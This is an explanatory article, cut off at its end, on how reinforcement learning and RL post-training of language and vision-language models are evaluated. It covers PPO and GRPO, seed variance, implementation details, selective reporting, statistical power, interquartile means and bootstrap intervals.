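# Reliable Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning and the Missing Standard for RL Post-Training of Language and Vision-Language Models

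## What is measured when a model is trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates the outcome, and changes so that well-rated behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers long used RL mainly for games, robots and simulated control tasks. AI developers now also apply it to language models, and to models that process images as well as text, after their initial training on large collections of data. This is called RL post-training. Measuring whether it worked is difficult because two training runs with the same code can produce different models, and the same model can get different scores on the same test.

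### A small control task

The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* environment is a standard beginner's exercise. A pole stands on a cart that slides along a track, and at every step the program pushes the cart left or right. It chooses the direction based on four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each step earns a reward of +1. The attempt ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The total reward is therefore the number of steps in the attempt, and a perfect score is 500.

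The terms in OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial for newcomers, apply to this example. The *policy* is the rule that turns the four numbers into a push. In modern work it is a neural network that usually assigns a probability to each action and samples one accordingly. One attempt from start to finish is an *episode*, or rollout. The sum of its rewards is the *return*, and training aims for a policy with the highest possible expected return.

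Chance affects training in several ways. Each episode starts from a slightly different position, the network starts from random weights, and the policy chooses its actions at random. The computer generates these random choices from a starting number, the *random seed*, so changing only the seed changes how training goes. A *run* is one complete training from a given starting point with a given seed. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of the run. A *learning curve* plots performance against the amount of training.

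### How the weights change

Most RL methods for language models descend from the policy gradient. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, estimate it as an average over a batch of sampled actions. For $N$ actions that is

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the policy took, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gave to that action. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. The *advantage* $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better the action was than the policy's average behaviour in that situation. Averaging over a batch gives the update, which makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse ones less likely.

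Collecting episodes is slow, and making several updates on each batch saves time. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that produced the data, and Schulman and colleagues found that further updates often became destructively large. Their remedy, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares each action's probability under the new and old weights and caps the credit for changing it. With a cap of 0.2, the credit stops growing once a good action's probability has risen by a fifth or a bad action's has fallen by a fifth. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* guide warns that the policy can still end up too far from the old one. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks with three seeds each, and scaled scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the cap and −0.39 without it.

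### The same loop with a language model

A language model is already a policy. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is one complete response. Reinforcement learning also requires a reward. Earlier post-training took it from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which responses people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on open post-training methods, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for a simpler method, in which the training questions have checkable answers and a program gives a fixed reward for a correct response and nothing for a wrong one.

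DeepSeek ran this loop at large scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model R1-Zero received each question in a fixed template and sampled 16 responses. A program compared each final answer with the known answer or, for programming problems, ran the code against test cases. A second rule rewarded responses that kept the reasoning and the answer inside the required markers. The training code then updated the weights and repeated the loop with new questions.

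To get from rewards to advantages, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from its earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO normally estimates the average outcome with a separate value model, about as large as the policy itself. GRPO drops that model and scores each response against the others to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are right, and the reward is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one response were right, its advantage would be about 3.9. If all 16 were right or all were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the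 question would give no training signal. GRPO keeps PPO's cap on each update. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), most RLVR systems of the time used GRPO.

Images change the training loop very little. In *Beyond Where to Look* (2026), a training item is a question, an image and a known answer, and the reward still depends only on whether the model's answer is right. A *vision-language model* (VLM) typically has an image encoder, a small connector and a language model that receives the connector's output. In *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models*, Ma, Chern and colleagues (2025) trained only the language model and froze the rest, because also training the other parts on a few thousand examples was slower and brought no significant gain.

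The usual alternative to RLVR is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which needs good worked answers for the model to learn to imitate. RLVR needs only the final answer and a way to check it.

### Steps and epochs

Progress along a run has several units, and papers mix them up easily. A *generation step* is one round of collecting responses. A *gradient step* is one computation of the gradient from part of that material, normally followed by a change to the weights. An *epoch* is one pass through the training questions. The ratios between them differ enormously from one project to the next, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero run and one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, on a set of 5,000 illustrated mathematics problems, show:

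| | *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | Ma and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses per generation step | 8,192 | 896 |
| Weight updates per generation step | 16 | 32 |
| Generation steps in the run | 650 | 150 |
| Weight updates in the run | 10,400 | 4,800 |
| Epochs | 1.6 | 30 |

An axis marked "steps" could thus end at 650 or 10,400 for the same DeepSeek run, depending on whether it counts generation steps or updates. DeepSeek counts updates. OpenAI's tutorial code uses "epoch" for a round of interaction, which Ma and colleagues would call a generation step. The appendix to their own paper swaps the epoch counts that the main text gives for the two datasets. The arithmetic supports the main text, since 5,000 questions at 896 per round make five full rounds per epoch, and 30 epochs make 150 rounds.

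### From sampled answers to a score

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the decoding settings determine how the software picks one. *Temperature* sharpens or flattens the probabilities. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, temperature 1 leaves them unchanged, temperature 0.5 turns them into roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and temperature 0 always picks the most likely token. *Top-p* excludes the least likely tokens. At a top-p of 0.85, the software draws only from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.85, which here is the first two.

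Unless the temperature is 0, the same model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The basic measure is therefore *pass@1*, the chance that a single answer is right. Researchers estimate it by averaging over several sampled answers, and some call the result *avg@k*. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on an open RL training system, reports an avg@32 of 50% on a competition benchmark. *QuestA* (2025), on a method that adds partial solutions to training questions, reports the same kind of average as "pass@1", typically from 32 responses sampled at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95. The number of answers averaged for a published pass@1 varies widely, from 1 to 64 among the open models in a table in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). The temperatures used for those models range from 0 to 0.7.

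*Pass@k* is a different quantity: the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. The obvious way to measure it is to sample exactly $k$ answers and see whether any is correct, but then each question counts as simply solved or unsolved, and the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead sampled a larger number $n$, counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged this expression over all questions:

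$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ answers that contain only wrong ones. With four answers, one of them right, there are six possible pairs, and three of them contain only wrong answers. Pass@2 is then 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Chen and colleagues showed that the simpler estimate based on the success rate of 0.25, 1 − 0.75² = 0.44, is biased and too low on average. For $k = 1$ the formula reduces to $c/n$, the plain average.

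A high pass@$k$ does not mean that a user would get a right answer, because somebody still has to recognise the correct response among the $k$. Chen and colleagues compare the measure to a choice by an oracle that knows the tests. Pass@$k$ also rewards variety, so the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Pass@$k$ can be much higher than pass@1. In *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model trained with the DAPO method scores 50% on a 2026 competition at $k = 1$ and 83% at $k = 256$.

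### Training questions, test questions and the usual benchmarks

Researchers divide their questions into a *training set*, which the model learns from, a *validation set* and a *test set*. They use the validation set to make decisions during training, such as which checkpoint to keep. They should not use the test set for any decision, so that its score is a fair estimate of performance on new questions. Ma and colleagues split one dataset of geometry problems into 2,101 questions for training, 300 for validation and 601 for testing. For their set of 5,000 training problems, they held out 100 for validation and took 100 test problems from a different benchmark to see whether the learning carried over to unfamiliar material.

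The same few public tests recur in evaluations of text-only mathematics. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong school students, and one year's papers make a benchmark of 30 problems. The AMC 2023 set has 40 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, and MATH-500 has 500 problems from a larger collection. One question is therefore worth 3.3 percentage points on AIME, 2.5 on AMC and 0.2 on MATH-500. These small sets are still in use. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, from June 2026, reports results on all of them, including the AIME of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

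### The trouble with a single final score

A single score for the finished model is often considered enough to evaluate ordinary fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues argue that RL needs more, because performance fluctuates during training and depends on the random seed, so the final score may partly depend on when training happened to stop.

The choice of summary can reverse a comparison. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with ACER on 49 Atari games, averaging three trials per game, and counted wins in two ways. PPO won 30 games and ACER 18 on average reward over all of training, which favors fast learning. ACER won 28 and PPO 19 on average reward over the last 100 episodes, which favors final performance.

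A training curve also shows events that the final score does not. R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, a gain that any reasonable summary would include. But only the curve shows that accuracy jumped at update 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length.

The choice of summary statistic matters more when gains are small. One of Ma and colleagues' models answered 28.0% of test questions correctly before training. After RL, it averaged 29.0% across all epochs and reached 35.2% at the best epoch, both averaged over three runs, so the gain could be reported as one point or seven. Their contrast between RL and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is weaker than they suggest, because the same model under SFT averaged 13.3% and peaked at 20.0%, a gap just as wide. SFT results may therefore also need more than one summary number.

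In April 2025, Ma and colleagues wrote that there was no standard way to assess RL training of language and vision-language models, and they proposed one, the MAYE scheme.

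## Why do repeated runs of the same algorithm give different results?

In reinforcement learning, each policy collects its own training data, so two runs that differ only in their random seed learn from different examples, whereas in supervised training they would learn from the same ones. For example, two cart-pole runs might start with identical weights, but by chance one policy pushes left where the other pushes right, and the first policy's pole falls a few steps earlier. The two batches now contain different situations, so the updates differ slightly. The updated policies then choose different pushes more often, and their next batches differ more. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this the cascading effect.

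The same thing can happen with a language model. Suppose a model solves a question 5% of the time and trains with GRPO on groups of 16 responses. The chance that a group contains no correct response, so that the model learns nothing from it, is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. So about half the time, only one of two identical copies of the model will learn from that question.

Small updates are enough to change an agent's behaviour. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) describes agents whose policy changed in a significant proportion of situations at every update, although each update used only 32 recorded steps. The paper also discusses an earlier experiment that shows why researchers cannot simply freeze the data. An agent trained on data from another copy of itself learned poorly, and training could collapse even when the agent started as a copy of a good policy. An agent that overrates an action will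 normally try it and get a low reward, but an agent that learns from another's data misses that correction.

### One source of chance at a time

Nagarajan and colleagues measured how much each source of randomness affects results. They tested deep Q-learning, which trains a network on random samples of stored experience to estimate the future reward of each action, on the Atari game Breakout. They first removed all randomness from the program, so that five runs gave identical results, and then restored one source at a time. Each condition had five runs of 20 million steps, and each final score is an average over 100 episodes.

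| What differed between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation, as % of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 |
| Which stored experience the program sampled | 132.8 | 6.7 |
| Rounding on the graphics processor (GPU) | 126.5 | 12.4 |
| Random exploratory actions | 126.9 | 16.9 |
| Randomness inside the game | 29.0 | 37.7 |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 43.6 |

Rounding differences alone can make runs diverge. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can change the last digits of the sum. The five runs that tested this effect had the same initial weights and random choices, and their agents played identically for tens of thousands of steps. Then the tiny differences changed an action, and by the end the scores had spread by 12%. The ranking of the sources of variation is less certain, because with five runs per group, Nagarajan and colleagues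 found no significant difference between the effects of initial weights and exploratory actions.

Rounding still causes runs to differ in the post-training of language models. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), six ways of executing the same computation produced models with similar solve rates (33% to 46%), but their rates of disclosing failure ranged from 19% to 85%. Repeating any one configuration exactly produced the same model, bit for bit.

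Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, doubt that so much variation is inherent. They trained one agent to control simulated bodies from images, with 40 seeds on each of five tasks chosen for their high variance. On the walking task, much of the spread came from a few runs that failed early and never recovered. In those runs, large values inside the network had pushed its outputs to the extremes of their range, where the gradient almost vanishes, so the policy could hardly learn. Rescaling one layer largely prevented this. Together with other fixes, it cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by more than a factor of three and raised the average reward.

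Bjorck and colleagues also trained pairs of runs that shared their initial weights and first experience but differed in everything else. The scores within a pair hardly correlated. This is compatible with the 43.6% in the table because the two experiments measure different things. Nagarajan and colleagues changed only the initial weights, so their result shows that changing the weights is enough to make runs diverge. It does not show that some initial weights lead to better scores than others. If they did, the two runs in each of Bjorck's pairs should have done well or badly together.

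Failed runs can also make an average misleading. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, note that training scores often form two clusters, one near the starting level and one near the final plateau, so the mean can fall between them at a score that hardly any run gets. They also distinguish variation between runs, fluctuation within a run, and variation among the episodes of one finished policy. Bjorck and colleagues found that the variation among episodes was small compared with the differences between runs.

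### Ten identical runs that looked like two algorithms

The study that made the problem widely known is Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They tested four algorithms:

- TRPO (trust region policy optimization), PPO's predecessor, which explicitly limits how far each update may move the policy
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which learns from stored experience
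- PPO
- ACKTR (actor critic using Kronecker-factored trust region), another method that limits the size of its updates.

In each task, a simulated body had to learn to move. Most experiments used Hopper, which has one leg, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. A wider comparison added Walker2d and Swimmer. Henderson and colleagues changed one setting at a time and trained with five seeds per setting.

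In "Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters", Henderson et al. trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with the same code and settings, changing only the seed. They then randomly split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was significant on a standard test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Many papers of the time compared algorithms on five runs or fewer, so a published improvement could have come from the seeds alone.

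The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and the published figure shows only one of them. The test also averaged over the whole learning curve instead of comparing one final score per run. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give a better idea of the frequency. They first repeated the demonstration with "Algo1" and "Algo2", which differed significantly with five seeds each (p = 0.031) but were the same DDPG code. Then they took 42 runs of one algorithm and split them at random many times. With groups of five, the tests found a false difference between 5% and 10% of the time, depending on the test, although both were set to a false positive rate of 5%. A single comparison of five runs against five is therefore somewhat less reliable than it looks. The larger danger comes from making many comparisons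 and publishing only the favorable ones.

### Details in the code

Seeds are only part of the explanation, because two algorithms usually also differ in details that their papers barely mention. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine such details in the standard PPO code. For example, the code rescales rewards, normalises observations, starts from specially scaled weights and sometimes lowers the learning rate during training. The TRPO code used for comparison had none of the nine, so they trained both algorithms with and without these details on tasks including Humanoid, a simulated human body, using at least 80 agents for each estimate.

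| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRPO without the details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

The usual comparison is between the last row and the first, and PPO wins on every task. Without the details, PPO's lead disappears on Walker2d and shrinks to about a fifth on Hopper and two fifths on Humanoid. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details beats the full PPO.

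Engstrom and colleagues go further and say that the choice of core algorithm has no significant effect once the implementation details are equal. Their own results do not quite support this, since PPO and TRPO with those details differ by 224 points on Humanoid, and their confidence intervals are far apart. The comparison also favoured TRPO, because they searched for the best combination of details for TRPO but kept the standard ones for PPO.

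They also tested the cap on updates, which had seemed essential in Schulman and colleagues' experiments. With well-chosen implementation details, Engstrom's version without the cap scored 831 on Humanoid against 806 for standard PPO, 2,371 against 2,513 on Hopper, and a clearly worse 2,867 against 3,292 on Walker2d. PPO can sometimes do about as well without the cap partly because each round of updates starts with the new and old policies equal, so the cap has no effect on the first step. How far the policy moves then depends heavily on the optimizer and its settings.

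In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) studied the details on a much larger scale. On-policy methods, such as PPO, learn from data that the current policy has just collected. The team built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated control tasks. They sorted the choices into eight groups and varied all the choices in a group at random, because changing one at a time would have missed their interactions. They trained each combination with three seeds and used the median result as its score.

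One of the most influential choices, which papers rarely mention, was to give the policy's last layer smaller initial weights, so that the policy's first actions hardly depend on its observations. This improved performance on Humanoid by 66%. Other choices helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Normalising the value estimates, for example, was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but harmful on Walker2d. Clipping those estimates, one of the nine details in the PPO code, made results worse at every setting tried. The core algorithm also mattered, as PPO's training objective beat the five alternatives tested on four of the five tasks, although those alternatives did not include TRPO.

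A paper that compares its own well-tuned code with somebody else's baseline measures the combined effect of the new idea and the differences in implementation and tuning. Running more seeds does not separate these effects, because each codebase's details stay the same in every run.

### Same code, new code and new tasks

"Reproducible" can mean that the same code gives the result again, that newly written code gives the same result, or that the result also holds on other tasks.

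With enough care, the same code can be made to give exactly the same result each time. *GzDRL* (2026), a paper on training with the Gazebo robot simulator, reports five runs with one seed that produced identical weights at every checkpoint. With five different seeds, the final return had a standard deviation of 7% of the mean. Exact repetition usually fails on a different machine, however. Nagarajan and colleagues ran their deterministic program on two computers with different hardware and software and got different learning curves. Exact repetition helps people find errors and check what a program did, but it is weak evidence that a method works, because a lucky run repeats just as exactly as a typical one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly asks that others can trace the experiment and that its conclusions do not depend on one seed, but it does not require bit-identical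 runs.

Different implementations of the same algorithm can give different results. Henderson and colleagues ran three public versions of TRPO with the same network sizes. On HalfCheetah, the original code scored 1,939, the rllab library's version 834 and OpenAI's version 205, but OpenAI's version did best on Hopper. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games. Three reached superhuman scores in half of their trials, and the other two in less than 15%. The causes were mostly small differences in the code. In a pilot study of deep Q-learning, for example, one library began to reduce random exploration immediately, while another started much later. Hundal and colleagues then repeated a published comparison with a different implementation of DDPG, and two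 of the three outcomes they tested reversed. They also identified 23 papers that had treated implementations as interchangeable.

**New tasks.** Henderson and colleagues' wider comparison gave the following average returns:

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Swimmer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDPG | 5,037 | 1,632 | 1,582 | 31 |
| ACKTR | 3,888 | 2,546 | 2,285 | 50 |
| PPO | 3,043 | 2,715 | 2,926 | 107 |
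| TRPO | 1,255 | 2,965 | 3,072 | 214 |

The algorithms' ranking on HalfCheetah is exactly reversed on the other three tasks. Five seeds are too few to trust every position, but the confidence intervals of DDPG and TRPO do not overlap on any task, so at least the reversal between those two is real. A DDPG paper that reported only HalfCheetah could have given a false picture of the method even with flawless code and many seeds. The return can also be misleading. On Swimmer, a policy can collect about 130 points by curling up and flailing, without learning to swim.

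### Reporting only the best runs

When runs vary this much, researchers can make a result look better by choosing which runs to report. Henderson and colleagues listed how many runs seven well-known papers had reported. Two of the papers reported only their best runs. The paper that introduced ACKTR used the top two or three, and *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) used the top five. None of the others reported more than nine runs.

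In Colas and colleagues' data, ten DDPG runs on HalfCheetah averaged 3,690, with a standard deviation of 1,086. If such scores follow a bell curve, the best three of ten will average about 1,150 points above the algorithm's true mean, a gain of nearly a third with no change to the algorithm. That gain is about 70% of the difference Colas and colleagues measured between this version of DDPG and a better one.

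Using the best score from each run has a similar effect. Nagarajan and colleagues describe averaging the highest score each run reached at any evaluation as common practice. Their five Breakout runs with different initial weights averaged 108.6 at the end of training and 131.2 by this method. The method also changed which source of randomness looked important. The spread from sampling stored experience was 6.7% in the final scores and 21.5% in the best scores, mainly because one network briefly scored over 200.

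*Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers can bias their results without realizing it, because trying several seeds and keeping a good one amounts to making several comparisons and reporting one. Readers can correct for this only if a paper states how many runs there were and how the authors chose among them.

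## How many runs are needed, and how should they be summarised?

Even when researchers report every run, five or ten runs give only a rough estimate of a method's average performance. In a worked example, Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah with five runs each. One version explored by adding noise to its actions and averaged 3,523 points. The other added noise to the weights of its network and averaged 4,905. The standard deviations were 1,341 and 990, so a few lucky seeds could account for the gap of 1,382 points.

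### Two kinds of error

A statistical test starts by assuming that both methods have the same true mean. The *p-value* is the probability, under this assumption, of a difference at least as large as the measured one. If it is below a threshold, usually 0.05, researchers call the difference significant. A *false positive* is a significant result for two equally good methods, and a threshold of 0.05 should limit false positives to 5% of comparisons between such methods. A *false negative* is a failure to detect a real difference. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

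Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads. For $N$ runs of each method, with means $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, it uses

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/N + s_2^2/N}}$$

The denominator is the standard error of the difference, which estimates how much the difference would vary across repeats of the whole experiment. In the DDPG example it is 745, so $t$ is 1.85. The threshold for significance is 1.96 with many runs but about 2.3 with five, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviations. The p-value was 0.1, so the difference was not significant. Colas and colleagues then ran each version ten times and found a significant difference of 1,633 points, so the first result was probably a false negative.

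### From a difference to a number of runs

Researchers can estimate in advance how many runs they need. Suppose both methods have standard deviation $s$, the true difference is $d$, and each method gets $n$ runs. The standard error of the difference is then $s\sqrt{2/n}$. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the measured difference must exceed $z_a = 1.96$ standard errors. A measured difference will do so 80% of the time if the true difference is another $z_b = 0.84$ standard errors beyond that threshold. This gives $d = (z_a + z_b)\,s\sqrt{2/n}$, and therefore

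$$n = \frac{2(z_a + z_b)^2 s^2}{d^2} \approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

Reliably detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes 16 runs per method, and detecting half that difference takes about four times as many, 63. With three runs per method, the smallest difference a study can reliably detect is about 2.3 standard deviations, or about 3.1 under the stricter thresholds of the t-distribution. The same rule applies to post-training. If a model's final accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 98.

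Simulations agree with the formula. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, drew artificial scores from two bell curves with equal spread and counted how often Welch's test detected the difference:

| True difference | 3 runs each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half a standard deviation | 5% | 9% | 19% |
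| One standard deviation | 12% | 27% | 55% |
| Two standard deviations | 37% | 77% | 99% |

Twenty runs raised the power to 86% for a difference of one standard deviation, but only to 34% for a difference of half a standard deviation. The guide recommends about 100 runs for the smaller difference. That is more than the formula requires, perhaps because the simulations tested nothing between 50 runs, which gave a power of 69%, and 100 runs, which gave 94%.

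Low power also makes statistically significant differences look larger than they are. With five runs per method, a measured difference must be at least about 1.5 standard deviations to be significant. If the true advantage is one standard deviation, significant results will therefore generally overstate it by half or more. Replications will tend to find a smaller gain, even if the method works and nobody made a mistake.

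Planning also requires an estimate of $s$, and a small pilot study often underestimates it. In an example from Colas and colleagues' 2018 paper, an unlucky but ordinary pilot of five runs led to a plan for 7 runs when 17 were needed. They recommend using at least 20 pilot runs, then planning more runs for the main study than the power calculation prescribes. Separately, their own DDPG calculation overestimated the power of ten runs. Their figure of 81% matches a one-sided test, which counts only an advantage in the expected direction. A two-sided test has a power of about 69% with ten runs and needs about 13 to reach 80%.

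Some authors choose the number of runs by checking how quickly the uncertainty shrinks as they add more. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, uses ten seeds because its confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly afterwards. Intervals for a mean always narrow in roughly this way. The standard 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations to either side at three runs, 1.2 at five, 0.7 at ten and 0.5 at twenty. Whether ten runs are enough depends on the size of the difference between the methods, which the slower narrowing does not show.

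Each additional comparison raises the number of runs needed. If a paper makes ten independent comparisons between equally good methods, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, the threshold falls to 0.005 and the number of runs needed rises from 16 to 27. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also suggests a less strict alternative, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

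### A hundred runs of each Atari method

Most papers compare methods on a collection of tasks, with only a few runs on each because compute is limited. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examines how reliable the resulting rankings are. Its main case is Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that limits training to 100,000 steps per game, or two to three hours of play. Earlier papers had mostly used three or five runs per game, but Agarwal and colleagues trained five published methods (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on each game. Including a variant of DrQ and some extra runs, the study took 18,200 training runs and at least 2,400 days of GPU time.

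Because raw scores on different games are not comparable, researchers rescale them so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Papers using this benchmark usually averaged the runs within each game and reported the median of the 26 averages. Agarwal and colleagues repeatedly drew small sets from their 100 runs to see what a paper with few runs might have reported. The medians varied so widely that some published rankings were probably wrong. For example, OTR scored higher than DER in published results, but the larger sample suggests that DER may be better.

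The median was also biased, because noise in the game averages changes which games end up in the middle. More runs reduce that noise. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the value with 100 runs. That difference is more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over the DrQ variant. In a test with artificially raised scores, confirming a 25% improvement in the median took 25 runs per game, and confirming a 10% improvement took 100.

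Different scoring rules accounted for other apparent progress. The CURL paper reported the best of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored the older method DER the same way, its score rose far above CURL's published one. Another method, SUNRISE, used the best of eight settings for each game. To imitate this, Agarwal and colleagues gave DER a dummy setting that had no effect on training and kept the best of eight equivalent configurations. This alone reproduced much of SUNRISE's reported advantage over DER.

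### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommend replacing the median with the *interquartile mean* (IQM), which is the average of the middle half of the scores. For example, the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 4.0 have a mean of 0.9, which is higher than six of the eight scores because the last one is so large. The median is 0.5. The IQM is the average of the middle four scores (0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6), which is also 0.5.

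If the three lowest scores all fell to zero, the median would stay at 0.5, but the IQM would drop to 0.4. The IQM is also less noisy, because it averages the middle half of the scores, while the median depends on only one or two. In the Atari data, going from 3 runs to 100 changed SPR's expected median by 0.05 and its expected IQM by 0.006.

On a benchmark, the IQM calculation pools the runs from all games. With 26 games and ten runs each, it discards the 65 lowest and 65 highest of the 260 scores. If all of a method's runs on a very hard game are in the lowest quarter of its scores, the whole game is excluded, and a modest improvement on it leaves the IQM unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting other measures, such as the *optimality gap*, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. For the eight scores above and a target of 1, the gap is 0.475.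 The score of 4.0 adds nothing to the gap because it exceeds the target, and no low scores are discarded.

### Intervals from resampling

Pooled scores rarely follow a bell curve, so the simple formulas for uncertainty may not hold. The *bootstrap* uses the measured scores as a stand-in for all the scores the method might have produced. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a *stratified* bootstrap, which resamples each game's runs separately. For each game, a program draws as many runs as there were originally, putting each run back after drawing it, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. The program computes the IQM of the new collection and repeats the procedure, typically 50,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

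The bootstrap is unreliable with very few runs. With three runs on a single task, one resample in 27, or 3.7%, consists of three copies of the highest score. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is the highest score and, by the same reasoning, its lower limit is the lowest. If the scores are symmetrically distributed, three runs fall on both sides of the true mean only 75% of the time, so the supposed 95% interval misses the true mean in one experiment out of four.

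Simulations by Colas and colleagues show the same problem. When the true difference was half a standard deviation, a bootstrap test detected it 30% of the time with two runs per method, 23% with three and 21% with five. The detection rate should rise with more runs, but it was highest with two because the test's intervals were far too narrow. The test also produced many false positives. The 2019 guide advises against bootstrap tests with fewer than 50 runs.

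Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless found that stratified intervals worked well with about ten runs per game, though three were too few. The two findings are compatible because ten runs on each of 26 games provide 260 scores, and errors in individual games partly cancel out. For the mean on a single game, their bootstrap intervals needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games 30 were not enough. Welch's test is therefore safer for a single task with five or ten runs, although Colas and colleagues found that its false positive rate could reach about 10% when one method's scores were strongly skewed.

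Three runs remain common when training is expensive. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) compares two ways of training agents for tasks such as online shopping, using three seeds in each of three environments, and reports bootstrap intervals for the differences. The paper acknowledges that the coverage of these intervals is only approximate, and instead emphasises that the new method won all nine comparisons. This is better evidence, because if the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, the new one would have only a 1 in 512 chance of winning all nine.

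A stratified interval also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of games, because it estimates only how the result would vary with new runs on the same games. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well, the intervals became much wider. A narrow interval on Atari therefore does not show that a method will do well on other games.

### Tests or intervals

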